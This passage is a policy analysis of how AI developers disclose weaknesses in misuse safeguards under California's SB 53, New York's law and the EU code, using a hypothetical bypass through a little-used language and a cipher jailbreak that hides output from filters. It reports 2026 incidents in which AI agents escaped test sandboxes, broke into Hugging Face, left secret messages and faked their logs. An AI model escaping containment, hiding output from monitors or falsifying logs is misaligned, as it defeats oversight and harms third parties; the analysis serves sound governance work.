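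Most of the detail on cyber misuse appears to be voluntary under the state laws, which cover only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. Fable 5.1's underlying model is in the lower tier, where large operations still depend on human input.

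Anthropic had to summarise the assessment that put the model in the lower tier. It probably did not have to explain which requests its filters allow, how often they block harmless work, or that they can be jailbroken. Anthropic writes that it "chose" to add the extra blocks because the model had performed so strongly. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably did not have to disclose the six jailbreaks in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which also involved cyber misuse.

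A company's own framework can make such details compulsory. But Anthropic describes its risk reports as a commitment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from its compliance framework. If SB 53 binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the company could probably stop publishing its reasons for calling the biological risk "not negligible" without breaking that law.

Developers were already publishing weaknesses in their safeguards before the law applied. In August 2025, the month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, and that OpenAI was patching it. The law can hardly have caused that disclosure, although developers knew by then that legislation was likely.

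California's SB 53 probably makes more difference to developers that publish little. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A large frontier developer that did this today would break the law, but it could comply by publishing a short report that mentions no weaknesses in its safeguards.

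### How the reports compare with outside tests

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but it was one of two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models. This is probably because classifiers caught what the model itself let through. SecureBio found the same pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra, where the full product blocked requests that an early variant had almost never refused by itself.

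A developer could therefore make the same product look weak or strong by choosing which layer to report. The figure for the full product is closer to what an ordinary attacker faces, but readers need both figures.

Claude Fable 5 was the other model that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. That result and the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension are both consistent with Anthropic's June card, which described the safeguards as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Almost any finding short of an easy jailbreak would have fit that description.

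OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports the testers' effort as well as their results. OpenAI's red-teamers spent about 229 hours for each universal jailbreak they found, while the UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the teams may have had different access and targets, and the red-teamers' total may include many hours by people who found nothing. But they show that a number of hours means little without information about the testers' skill and starting point. If OpenAI had published only its own red-teamers' figure, the safeguards would have looked much harder to break.

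The UK institute had broken every system it tested among models released up to October 2025, so a universal jailbreak existed for each of them. If a developer's report on one of these models mentioned no universal jailbreak, the developer either had not yet found one or had left it out.

That inference is weaker for newer models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of them below an estimated cost of $14,000, so a report that mentions no universal jailbreak may be accurate for attackers with small budgets. The report would be more informative if the developer stated the budget.

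### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, so the framework's wording partly determines what future reports must contain. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined all twelve frameworks that companies had published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion that the framework doesn't address at all to 100% for one where it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

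Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the study's findings on misuse safeguards for six of the developers.

| Developer | Overall score | What the framework promised safeguards would achieve or include | What it promised about checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | At one capability level, realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently | Stress-testing |
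| OpenAI | 33% | Resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and wider access only for vetted users | A list of "potential" assessments, with no commitment to run them |
| Meta | 21% | Risk reduced to "moderate levels", which it did not define | Stress-testing, but only for models it is not considering for external release |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Measures that its safeguards "may include" | An internal process to evaluate "effectiveness and limitations of mitigations" |
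| Amazon | 18% | A list of measures, not tied to levels of capability | Evaluating the model again with safeguards on |
| xAI | 16% | A list of measures, not tied to levels of capability | Less than the other five |

No framework scored above 10% for stating a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This matters for SB 53 because if a developer promises only that risk will be "moderate", no test result can show that it broke the promise.

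Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to addressing known limits, because its process is supposed to examine the limitations of safeguards. But that wording commits the company only to evaluating those limitations internally, not to publishing them.

Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI and G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, described any process for outsiders to verify that safeguards against misuse are good enough, and each decides for itself whether to use it. None of the twelve promised not to interfere with what external evaluators report, so all scored 0% on that criterion.

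The study is limited because it covers frameworks and not system cards, so a company that commits to little in its framework would score badly even if it publishes a lot. It also measures only whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The ranking depends on which documents an assessment considers. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's scores are more useful for learning what a company has committed to do, while broader assessments like AI Lab Watch's are better for learning what it does in practice.

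The scores also apply to frameworks from before the state laws took effect. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025 and revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published a new framework in May. Revisions do not always improve a framework, though. For example, xAI's final framework of August 2025 dropped the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds.

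### Why passing a test cannot prove that a weakness is absent

Even if a developer reported every test result, the results would not fully support the claim that its safeguards are adequate. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call such claims "fragile assurance". They define a safety claim as fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the kind of evidence offered cannot support the claim, so a fragile claim may still be true.

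A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate can be hard for outsiders to check, because they usually lack the developer's test set and its access to the model with individual safeguard layers switched off. The evidence for the claim can also be incomplete, since the failure of some attacks doesn't establish that all others would fail.

Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks to find out how far AI rules rely on claims of this kind. For each, they identified what developers must produce, what would have to be true of the model for that material to be meaningful, what evidence the rule accepts, and how much access to the model that evidence requires. They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, routinely get. A green rating means that evaluators can already check the claims. Amber means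 that they could check them partly, or with better access arrangements, and red means that the necessary access is not in general use.

Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber, including the EU code of practice. Only Singapore's testing scheme was rated partial green, because it makes only narrow claims that a test can settle. SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the part of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems were rated red. One United Nations resolution received no colour.

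Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB 53 is open to challenge. They give the law the same access level as the EU's duties for the most capable models, which they rate amber. They justify the difference by arguing that California requires claims about the absence of hidden objectives and about limited potential for loss of control. But the statute only requires developers to describe procedures and summarise assessments, not to prove that a danger is absent. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it provides for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 was one of only four entries, out of 21, that they checked against the primary texts.

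Their main argument, which doesn't depend on these ratings, is that no amount of good behaviour in tests can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that has none. The argument concerns models that deceive their testers, which is not the usual problem with misuse.

A related problem with testing misuse safeguards is that attackers can choose requests unlike those the developer tested. Suppose the hypothetical filter from the earlier examples blocked all of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a certain type. The developer could then be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than about 0.3% of requests of that type. But the test would not measure how often the filter misses other types of request, and attackers will look for types that were not tested.

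Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing can establish narrower claims, including limits on robustness and evidence that a model has a given capability. In the trial scheme they propose, a developer would have to put its claim in the form "the model reliably does X in context C". Their example of X is refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon. An independent verifier would check the claim on a test set that the developer doesn't control.

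The three kinds of statement about a safeguard differ widely in how easily they can be checked. A verifier can reproduce a test result such as "The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 single requests in English." A known weakness is often even easier to check, because one working jailbreak proves that it exists. A statement that the safeguard is adequate is the hardest to check, because it implies that no serious weakness remains undiscovered. A law that accepts adequacy statements alone therefore collects the claims with the weakest support and misses those that outsiders could most easily confirm.

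Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that other industries show safety with tests and a structured argument. They agree that this works for narrow claims, but argue that aviation and medical devices fail in better understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry. Their answer is persuasive for hidden objectives but somewhat less so for filters, because developers and attackers have built up a long record of how filters fail.

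Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models' internal activity, for instance with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes may help explain why a model's own refusals fail, but an evaluator would learn little from them about whether users can evade the account checks around the model.

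### What a developer knew and left out

One developer might test its filter only in English because it never thought of other languages. Another might test twelve languages, find that the filter fails in one, and report only the English result. The two reports could be identical, so a reader could not tell which developer had left out a known failure.

Comparing reports with frameworks doesn't solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have strong internal practices but publish little about them, or may publish detailed commitments and not keep them, and that outsiders cannot tell which is true without independent audits. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics had to rely on passages that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

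Candid reports can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Critics can quote the six jailbreaks OpenAI disclosed and Anthropic's phrase "not negligible", while a company that publishes nothing similar may look safer to a customer who compares the reports quickly. The number of weaknesses a developer admits is therefore a poor measure of how weak its safeguards are, because it depends partly on how hard the developer looked and how much it was willing to say.

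Outside testers can reveal some of what a developer leaves out if they are free to publish. The public knows the details of the failure that OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio published its own account.

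## What must be disclosed when a safeguard fails after release

California and New York probably don't require a developer to report a serious safeguard gap it discovers after releasing a model if nobody has been hurt. A developer that has signed the EU code would usually have to tell the AI Office, but the code sets no firm deadline and doesn't clearly require the developer to tell the public.

### A bypass found a month after launch

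Before release, testers for the invented developer that signed the EU code got its model to complete 4 of 200 biological weapon tasks without triggering an alert. This 2% rate was well below the 10% the developer was willing to accept. The testers tested the model only in English.

Suppose the developer is a large frontier developer under both state laws, and New York's act is already in force. A month after launch, a researcher in its bug bounty programme reports that requests in one little-used language get past both the filter and the model's refusals. The developer repeats its test in that language, and the testers complete 120 of the 200 tasks, or 60%. It finds no sign in its logs that anyone has used the method to cause harm, and expects a fix to take three weeks.

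### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy) gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law (State Senate text) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in the same four ways.

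| Kind of incident | Why the bypass doesn't appear to qualify |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The researcher never touched the weights, and nobody was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | There has been no harm |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | The model did what a user asked, and nobody was injured |
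| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A user got around the controls, not the model |

The second kind has a high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If someone used the bypass to make a toxin that killed ten people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised.

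The bypass isn't an incident of the fourth kind, because that definition covers a model that deceives its developer, and here a user found a language that the safeguards handled badly. The bypass does meet part of the definition, which requires no harm, since a rise from 2% to 60% is good evidence of increased risk.

A jailbreak that tells the model to write its answer in cipher, so that the output filter can't read it, might come closer. The model then helps to hide its answer from the developer's monitoring, and neither law limits the clause to models that do so on their own initiative. The developer would reply that the clause is about models that act against their developers, and that a bug bounty is a test designed to elicit this behaviour. It would probably win, though the bug bounty argument would not help if a criminal had found the method first.

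Both laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. But this applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose the developer's logs showed that a user had obtained a full set of instructions through the bypass and was asking where to buy equipment. The 24-hour rule would probably not apply, even though many people would call that an imminent danger, because nobody has been hurt yet and the model has not deceived its developer. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

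Even when an incident is reportable, the state may learn little about the safeguard. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not require the developer to say which safeguard failed or whether the method used to bypass it still works. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

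### Whether other state duties fill the gap

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Discovering a bypass doesn't modify the model, so it doesn't trigger a new report. Neither law requires the developer to correct the report it published at launch, even if the 2% figure in that report is now badly out of date.

Fixing the bypass could trigger a new report if the developer retrains the model extensively. If it only adds the language to its filter, the model stays the same, and the developer can probably treat the change as too small to require a report. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so it largely sets this threshold itself. A report on the repaired model would summarise current assessments, but the developer would have no express duty to mention that the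 previous version was easy to misuse for several weeks.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover only risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so they don't cover a bypass available to customers.

A developer's own framework could require disclosure where the laws don't. If a developer promises in its framework to publish any bypass that raises success on dangerous tasks above 10%, it must keep that promise, but the laws don't require it to make one. The framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and such a bypass isn't one. If the failure leads the developer to make a material change to its framework, it has to publish a justification, which might mention the failure. A developer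 that only repairs its filter doesn't need to change the framework.

The ban on misleading statements restricts what the developer can say after the new test. The launch report was presumably accurate when it was written, but if a spokesperson repeats the 2% figure after the test, the company is making a new statement that it knows is wrong. The developer can avoid this problem by not discussing the safeguard until it is fixed.

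### What New York's amendment removed

New York's original RAISE Act would have given the state a much stronger basis for requiring a report of the bypass. AGORA's copy of the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 defines a "safety incident" to include "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and the "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Either counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon.

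The invented case fits this definition fairly well. The filter and refusals let through 60% of dangerous tasks in one language, which is arguably a critical failure, and the repeated test is evidence of increased risk. The developer might argue that a gap that existed from the start is not an "incident", or that a failure in one language is not "critical", as the bill defined neither word. It would also have had to consider whether the researcher's use of the model was unauthorised, which is doubtful if the bug bounty invited such attempts. A stranger's use of the same method would more clearly have been unauthorised.

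If the definition applied, the developer would have had 72 hours to inform the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The bill did not require public disclosure and required only a short statement, much like the current laws. But it allowed much larger penalties, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The 2026 amendment repealed this article and adopted California's four kinds of incident. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days. But developers will have to report a much narrower set of events to the state, because the amendment dropped the two kinds of incident most relevant to failed misuse safeguards.

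### Which parts of the EU code apply

Measure 7.6 of the EU code clearly covers the bypass. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The developer accepted the risk because testers completed 2% of the tasks, below the limit of 10%. In the new language, they completed 60%.

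This case matches one of the measure's examples almost exactly. In its original Model Report, the developer stated that its justification would no longer hold if attacks succeeded much more often in another language, and that condition has now been met.

A smaller failure would be easier to dispute. If testers had completed 12 of the 200 tasks in the new language, or 6%, the result would still be under the limit. But a 95% confidence interval around 6% reaches about 10%, which leaves none of the safety margin that the code requires, so the developer should probably still update its report. A developer could more easily avoid an update if it had justified its release only by saying that several layers of safeguards made misuse difficult, because it could claim that this was still true.

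The developer only has to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time", and must redo its full risk assessment, except for any parts that still hold. It then has five business days from approving the update internally to give the AI Office access. The good-faith extension of up to 15 business days, with an interim report in the meantime, is also available for updates. In the invented case, the AI Office might easily receive the full update after the three-week repair is finished. The developer doesn't appear to have to wait for the update before repairing the filter, since that rule applies only when a deliberate change to the model triggered the update.

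Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A developer could argue that a newly discovered bypass changes none of these, so the six-month rule doesn't guarantee that the bypass will be reported.

Measure 1.3 is about the framework, not the report on one model. It requires a signatory to reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. One example is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The bypass probably meets this description, although the developer could say that the filter was always weak in this language and so has not become less effective. In the reassessment, the developer should examine why its procedures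 allowed a release after tests in only one language. But if it concludes that the framework is still sound, the measure doesn't expressly require it to send the reassessment to the AI Office. The office receives the framework and any updates.

Measure 9.2 does not apply yet. It sets out what signatories must record and report about serious incidents, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", which describes the bypass very well. But first there has to be a serious incident, and the code's deadlines all refer to a model's involvement having led to some actual harm or breach:

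- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The bypass is at most a near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, but it has no reporting deadline of its own.

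If someone later died because of the bypass, the developer would have to send the AI Office an initial report within ten days. That report must describe the chain of events, so it would probably mention the bypass. The developer can leave the full analysis of which safeguards failed, and of any earlier near misses, for later reports. These are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

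None of these measures guarantees that customers or outside researchers will hear about the problem. The code's rule on public summaries also covers updates, but again only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. The developer would have a good reason to withhold the name of the language until it had fixed the filter, but much less reason to stay silent after that.

### The containment incidents of 2026

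The closest real case to the hypothetical one is the jailbreak that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. It probably fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident either, since a user's technique got past the safeguard and nothing public suggests that anyone was injured. The weakness became public through the suspension rather than through a reporting duty.

The incidents that did test the reporting rules were failures of containment, not misuse by customers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The developers were running the models themselves, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure how good its models were at hacking. The incidents show how officials interpret the reporting triggers, but they are not evidence about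 how well misuse safeguards work.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models' test environment had one route to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

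On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's explanation was that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Both reasons overstate what the law leaves out, because its fourth kind of incident doesn't require harm and the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

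In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth definition more carefully. They thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

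The evidence of deception later became much stronger. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring. Snow had testified before the report was published, though his office may have known more than the public did. After the report, the best remaining argument against a duty to report the hack was that it did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. The office did not appear to change its position, and told Mission Local in September that the law was not meant to require a report on "every cybersecurity incident" involving an AI company.

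New York's original definition, which never took effect, would probably have covered the hack, since it included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as well as failures of controls.

If California's officials don't consider an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company reportable, they are very unlikely to demand a report on a bypass with no victim. Arnold and Llerena criticize the definition more generally because it entitles the state to a report only if a model was being deceptive and the event shows greater catastrophic risk. A developer may need to investigate to find out whether either is true. They suggest instead requiring a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for example because it demonstrates a safety failure. This rule would cover the invented bypass.

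A narrow reporting trigger also makes it hard to know what developers have left unreported. Mission Local writes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the Office of Emergency Services has received no reports, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that a developer broke the law.

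### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

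OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" improves on the current law because a developer might have to act before anyone suffers a loss. But the proposal is aimed at incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A customer who gets a released model to explain how to make a pathogen has not bypassed a third party's security controls, so the hypothetical developer could still keep quiet about its filter.

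### The Commission's inquiries

In Europe, the same incidents led to the first enforcement work under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with the two companies by 31 July. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later, and by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

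OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. External evaluation and monitoring concern misuse as well as containment.

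The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that it could do so in December or January, and that a spokesperson said it was still assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the act covers such failures. This dispute would not affect the invented bypass, because the developer had already put the model on the market.

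The AI Office's power to ask questions may be more useful in such a case than the incident rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, and can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. A developer asked directly about known ways to bypass its biology filter would therefore risk a fine by leaving one out. But unless the developer promptly updates its Model Report, the AI Office has to think to ask while the bypass still works. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53 to demand answers about a released model's safeguards.

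## What theory and experiments show about when firms disclose bad news

The state laws let developers stay silent about most known limits, and under the EU code developers report mainly to the AI Office, so what the public learns depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s. They first showed that, under certain conditions, almost every firm will reveal bad news even if no law requires it. AI safeguards only partly meet those conditions, and later work found that requiring disclosure can give firms a reason to test less.

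### Why silence can give a firm away

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, set out the argument now known as unravelling. For example, four developers might have safeguards that stop 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the attacks in a standard test. Each knows its own figure and can prove it. Readers know the four figures but not which developer has which, and every developer wants readers to think as well of it as possible.

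If all four developers stay silent, readers can only assume each is at the average, about 66%. The developers at 95% and 80% would both do better by publishing. Once they have, readers know that the other two are at 60% and 30%, but not which is which, so they assume each is at 45%. Now the developer at 60% gains by publishing too. Readers can then work out that the last developer is at 30%, even if it stays silent.

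In Milgrom's version, a salesman may hide facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but cannot lie about them. The buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with each statement. If the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Someone reading an adequacy statement this sceptically would assume that the safeguards only just meet the developer's threshold, so any developer with better results would want to publish them.

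Milgrom points out that this assumes a lot, because the buyer must be able to check each fact and also the claim "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can check a jailbreak that a developer reports, but they can't easily check whether the developer has reported every jailbreak it knows about.

He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few results, in which case the salesman reports the best ones. If a developer has 40 test results and its summary has room for five, readers will see the top five. They can infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, but not how much worse they are. This is a problem for laws that require only "summaries".

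### What stops the unravelling

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the firm that makes it. Suppose that publishing hurts each developer as much as a 20-point drop in readers' estimates. The developer at 95% still publishes, because it ends up with the equivalent of 75 instead of the 66 it would get by staying silent. The developer at 80% then publishes too, because it gets 60 that way and would get 57 by staying silent with the other two. But the developer at 60% stays silent, because it would get only 40 by publishing and gets 45 by not publishing. The developer at 30% also stays silent, and readers estimate it at 45% because they can't tell it apart from the developer at 60%.

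How much disclosure harms an AI developer depends on how detailed it is and who sees it, so the theory predicts that developers will be more open about general weaknesses than specific ones, and more open in a confidential report than in a public one. Competition doesn't always lead firms to disclose more. Hotz and Xiao found that rival firms may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can push them into a price war.

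Ronald Dye identified a different obstacle in 1985: readers may not know whether a firm has any evidence to disclose. Suppose that two in three developers have never run the test, and that their safeguards are as good on average as everyone else's. Readers can't distinguish a developer that didn't test from one that tested and hid the result, so they will assume that any silent developer would score 62%, the average for the whole silent group. A developer that tested and scored 60% is therefore better off saying nothing, and one that scored 30% is assumed to be more than twice as good as it is. Developers that never tested are rated slightly lower as a result, since readers would otherwise have assumed they would score 66%.

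Unravelling can also fail because readers aren't suspicious enough of silence. If they keep assuming the average of 66% for any developer that says nothing, the developers at 60% and 30% will both stay silent, and readers will overrate both.

### Which conditions hold for AI safeguards

The condition that firms tell the truth holds fairly well. The bans on misleading statements give developers a reason not to invent results, and outside testers may catch those that do.

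It's less clear that readers will punish bad results. In Milgrom's model, poor quality harms the buyer, whereas misuse of an AI model mostly harms people other than the customer. A company that uses an AI model to write software loses little if someone else gets the same model to help with a pathogen, and it may even prefer weaker filters because they block fewer harmless requests. The pressure to reveal weaknesses therefore has to come from regulators, governments, investors and a few worried customers, a narrower group than the buyers in Milgrom's model.

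Readers also need a common scale for comparing safeguards. The four imagined developers all took the same test, but real developers report on different layers of safeguards, with different attacks and testers. FAR.AI's comparison of four models was useful partly because it put them on one scale. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether a developer has withheld a result, or what the result was.

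Dye's obstacle applies more to specific questions about testing than to general ones. Readers know that the leading developers attack their own safeguards, so a report with no test results would look suspicious. But outsiders don't know whether a developer also tested its safeguards in a particular language, or against tasks split across several accounts. The theory therefore predicts that developers will publish their main results and omit failures under conditions that readers wouldn't think to ask about.

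The law can change what people infer from a firm's silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that risk a lawsuit if they hide bad news. That risk made firms publish less good news, presumably because silence had become somewhat reassuring, but stricter law could still be an efficient way to get information to investors. California and New York probably don't punish developers merely for not mentioning a weakness, so a report that mentions none is much less reassuring there.

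### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far each developer either had a result or didn't. But developers decide what to test, and a disclosure rule can affect that decision.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their products for free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe that a silent seller lacks test results, since it could have tested for free, and they assume the worst about its product. If sellers must disclose all results, buyers can infer that a silent seller has none, because withholding them would be illegal. A seller can therefore avoid testing without seeming to hide something.

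Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the analysis to tests that cost money. The four figures from before show how it works. Take a developer that hasn't tested yet and is equally likely to turn out to be at 95%, 80%, 60% or 30%. Disclosure is voluntary, and readers credit silent developers with 62%, as in the example with untested developers. If this developer tests, it will publish a 95 or an 80 and hide a 60 or a 30, so it can expect credit for

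(95 + 80 + 62 + 62) / 4 ≈ 75%.

Without testing it gets 62%, so the test is worth about 13 points.

Suppose instead that the law requires developers to publish every result. Readers then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and they assume its result would be the overall average of 66%. A developer that tests must publish its result, which it can also expect to be 66% on average. Testing therefore has no expected benefit for the developer, so even a small cost is a reason not to do it.

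Polinsky and Shavell's own model is less extreme. They write π(h) for a firm's profit when consumers expect harm h from its product. Under a duty to disclose, knowing the true harm is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm, where E is the average over everything the test might show. This is above zero because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. If disclosure is voluntary, the information is worth

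E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)],

where s is the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm. The second amount is always larger, for two reasons. The firm can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test suffers from the suspicion that it is hiding one.

In the model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers every test result, but firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary. The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker when the aim is to learn about known limits. The benefit of the extra tests comes from the extra good news that firms publish, while the bad news stays hidden, and a regulator worried about misuse mainly needs the bad news.

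A firm in the model also can't make its product safer after a bad result, whereas a developer that finds a jailbreak can often fix it. Unpublished tests can therefore still protect people, so discouraging testing does more harm than the model implies. But developers should be harder to discourage, because they have a reason to test regardless of disclosure rules. Outsiders will test their AI systems after release, and developers would rather find any jailbreaks first.

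The effect is probably strongest for weaknesses that are expensive to fix and that outsiders are unlikely to find. There is also some evidence that disclosure requirements can lead people to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, concludes that advisers may do this even when it costs them money.

### Why disclosure may need a testing duty

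If a duty to disclose discourages testing, requiring tests as well can only partly solve the problem. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, but it can't, because it doesn't know what a firm could find out or at what cost. They give two American examples of required tests that leave out some risks. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't have to test them with a heavier one or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance against a flame for 30 minutes, but not for poisonous smoke.

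A testing duty for safeguards would have similar gaps. If a rule required testing with a thousand harmful requests in English, a developer could comply and learn nothing about how the safeguards perform in other languages. The EU code requires more thorough testing the more a release depends on safeguards, rather than a fixed list of tests, but this leaves the developer and the AI Office to argue about what is thorough enough.

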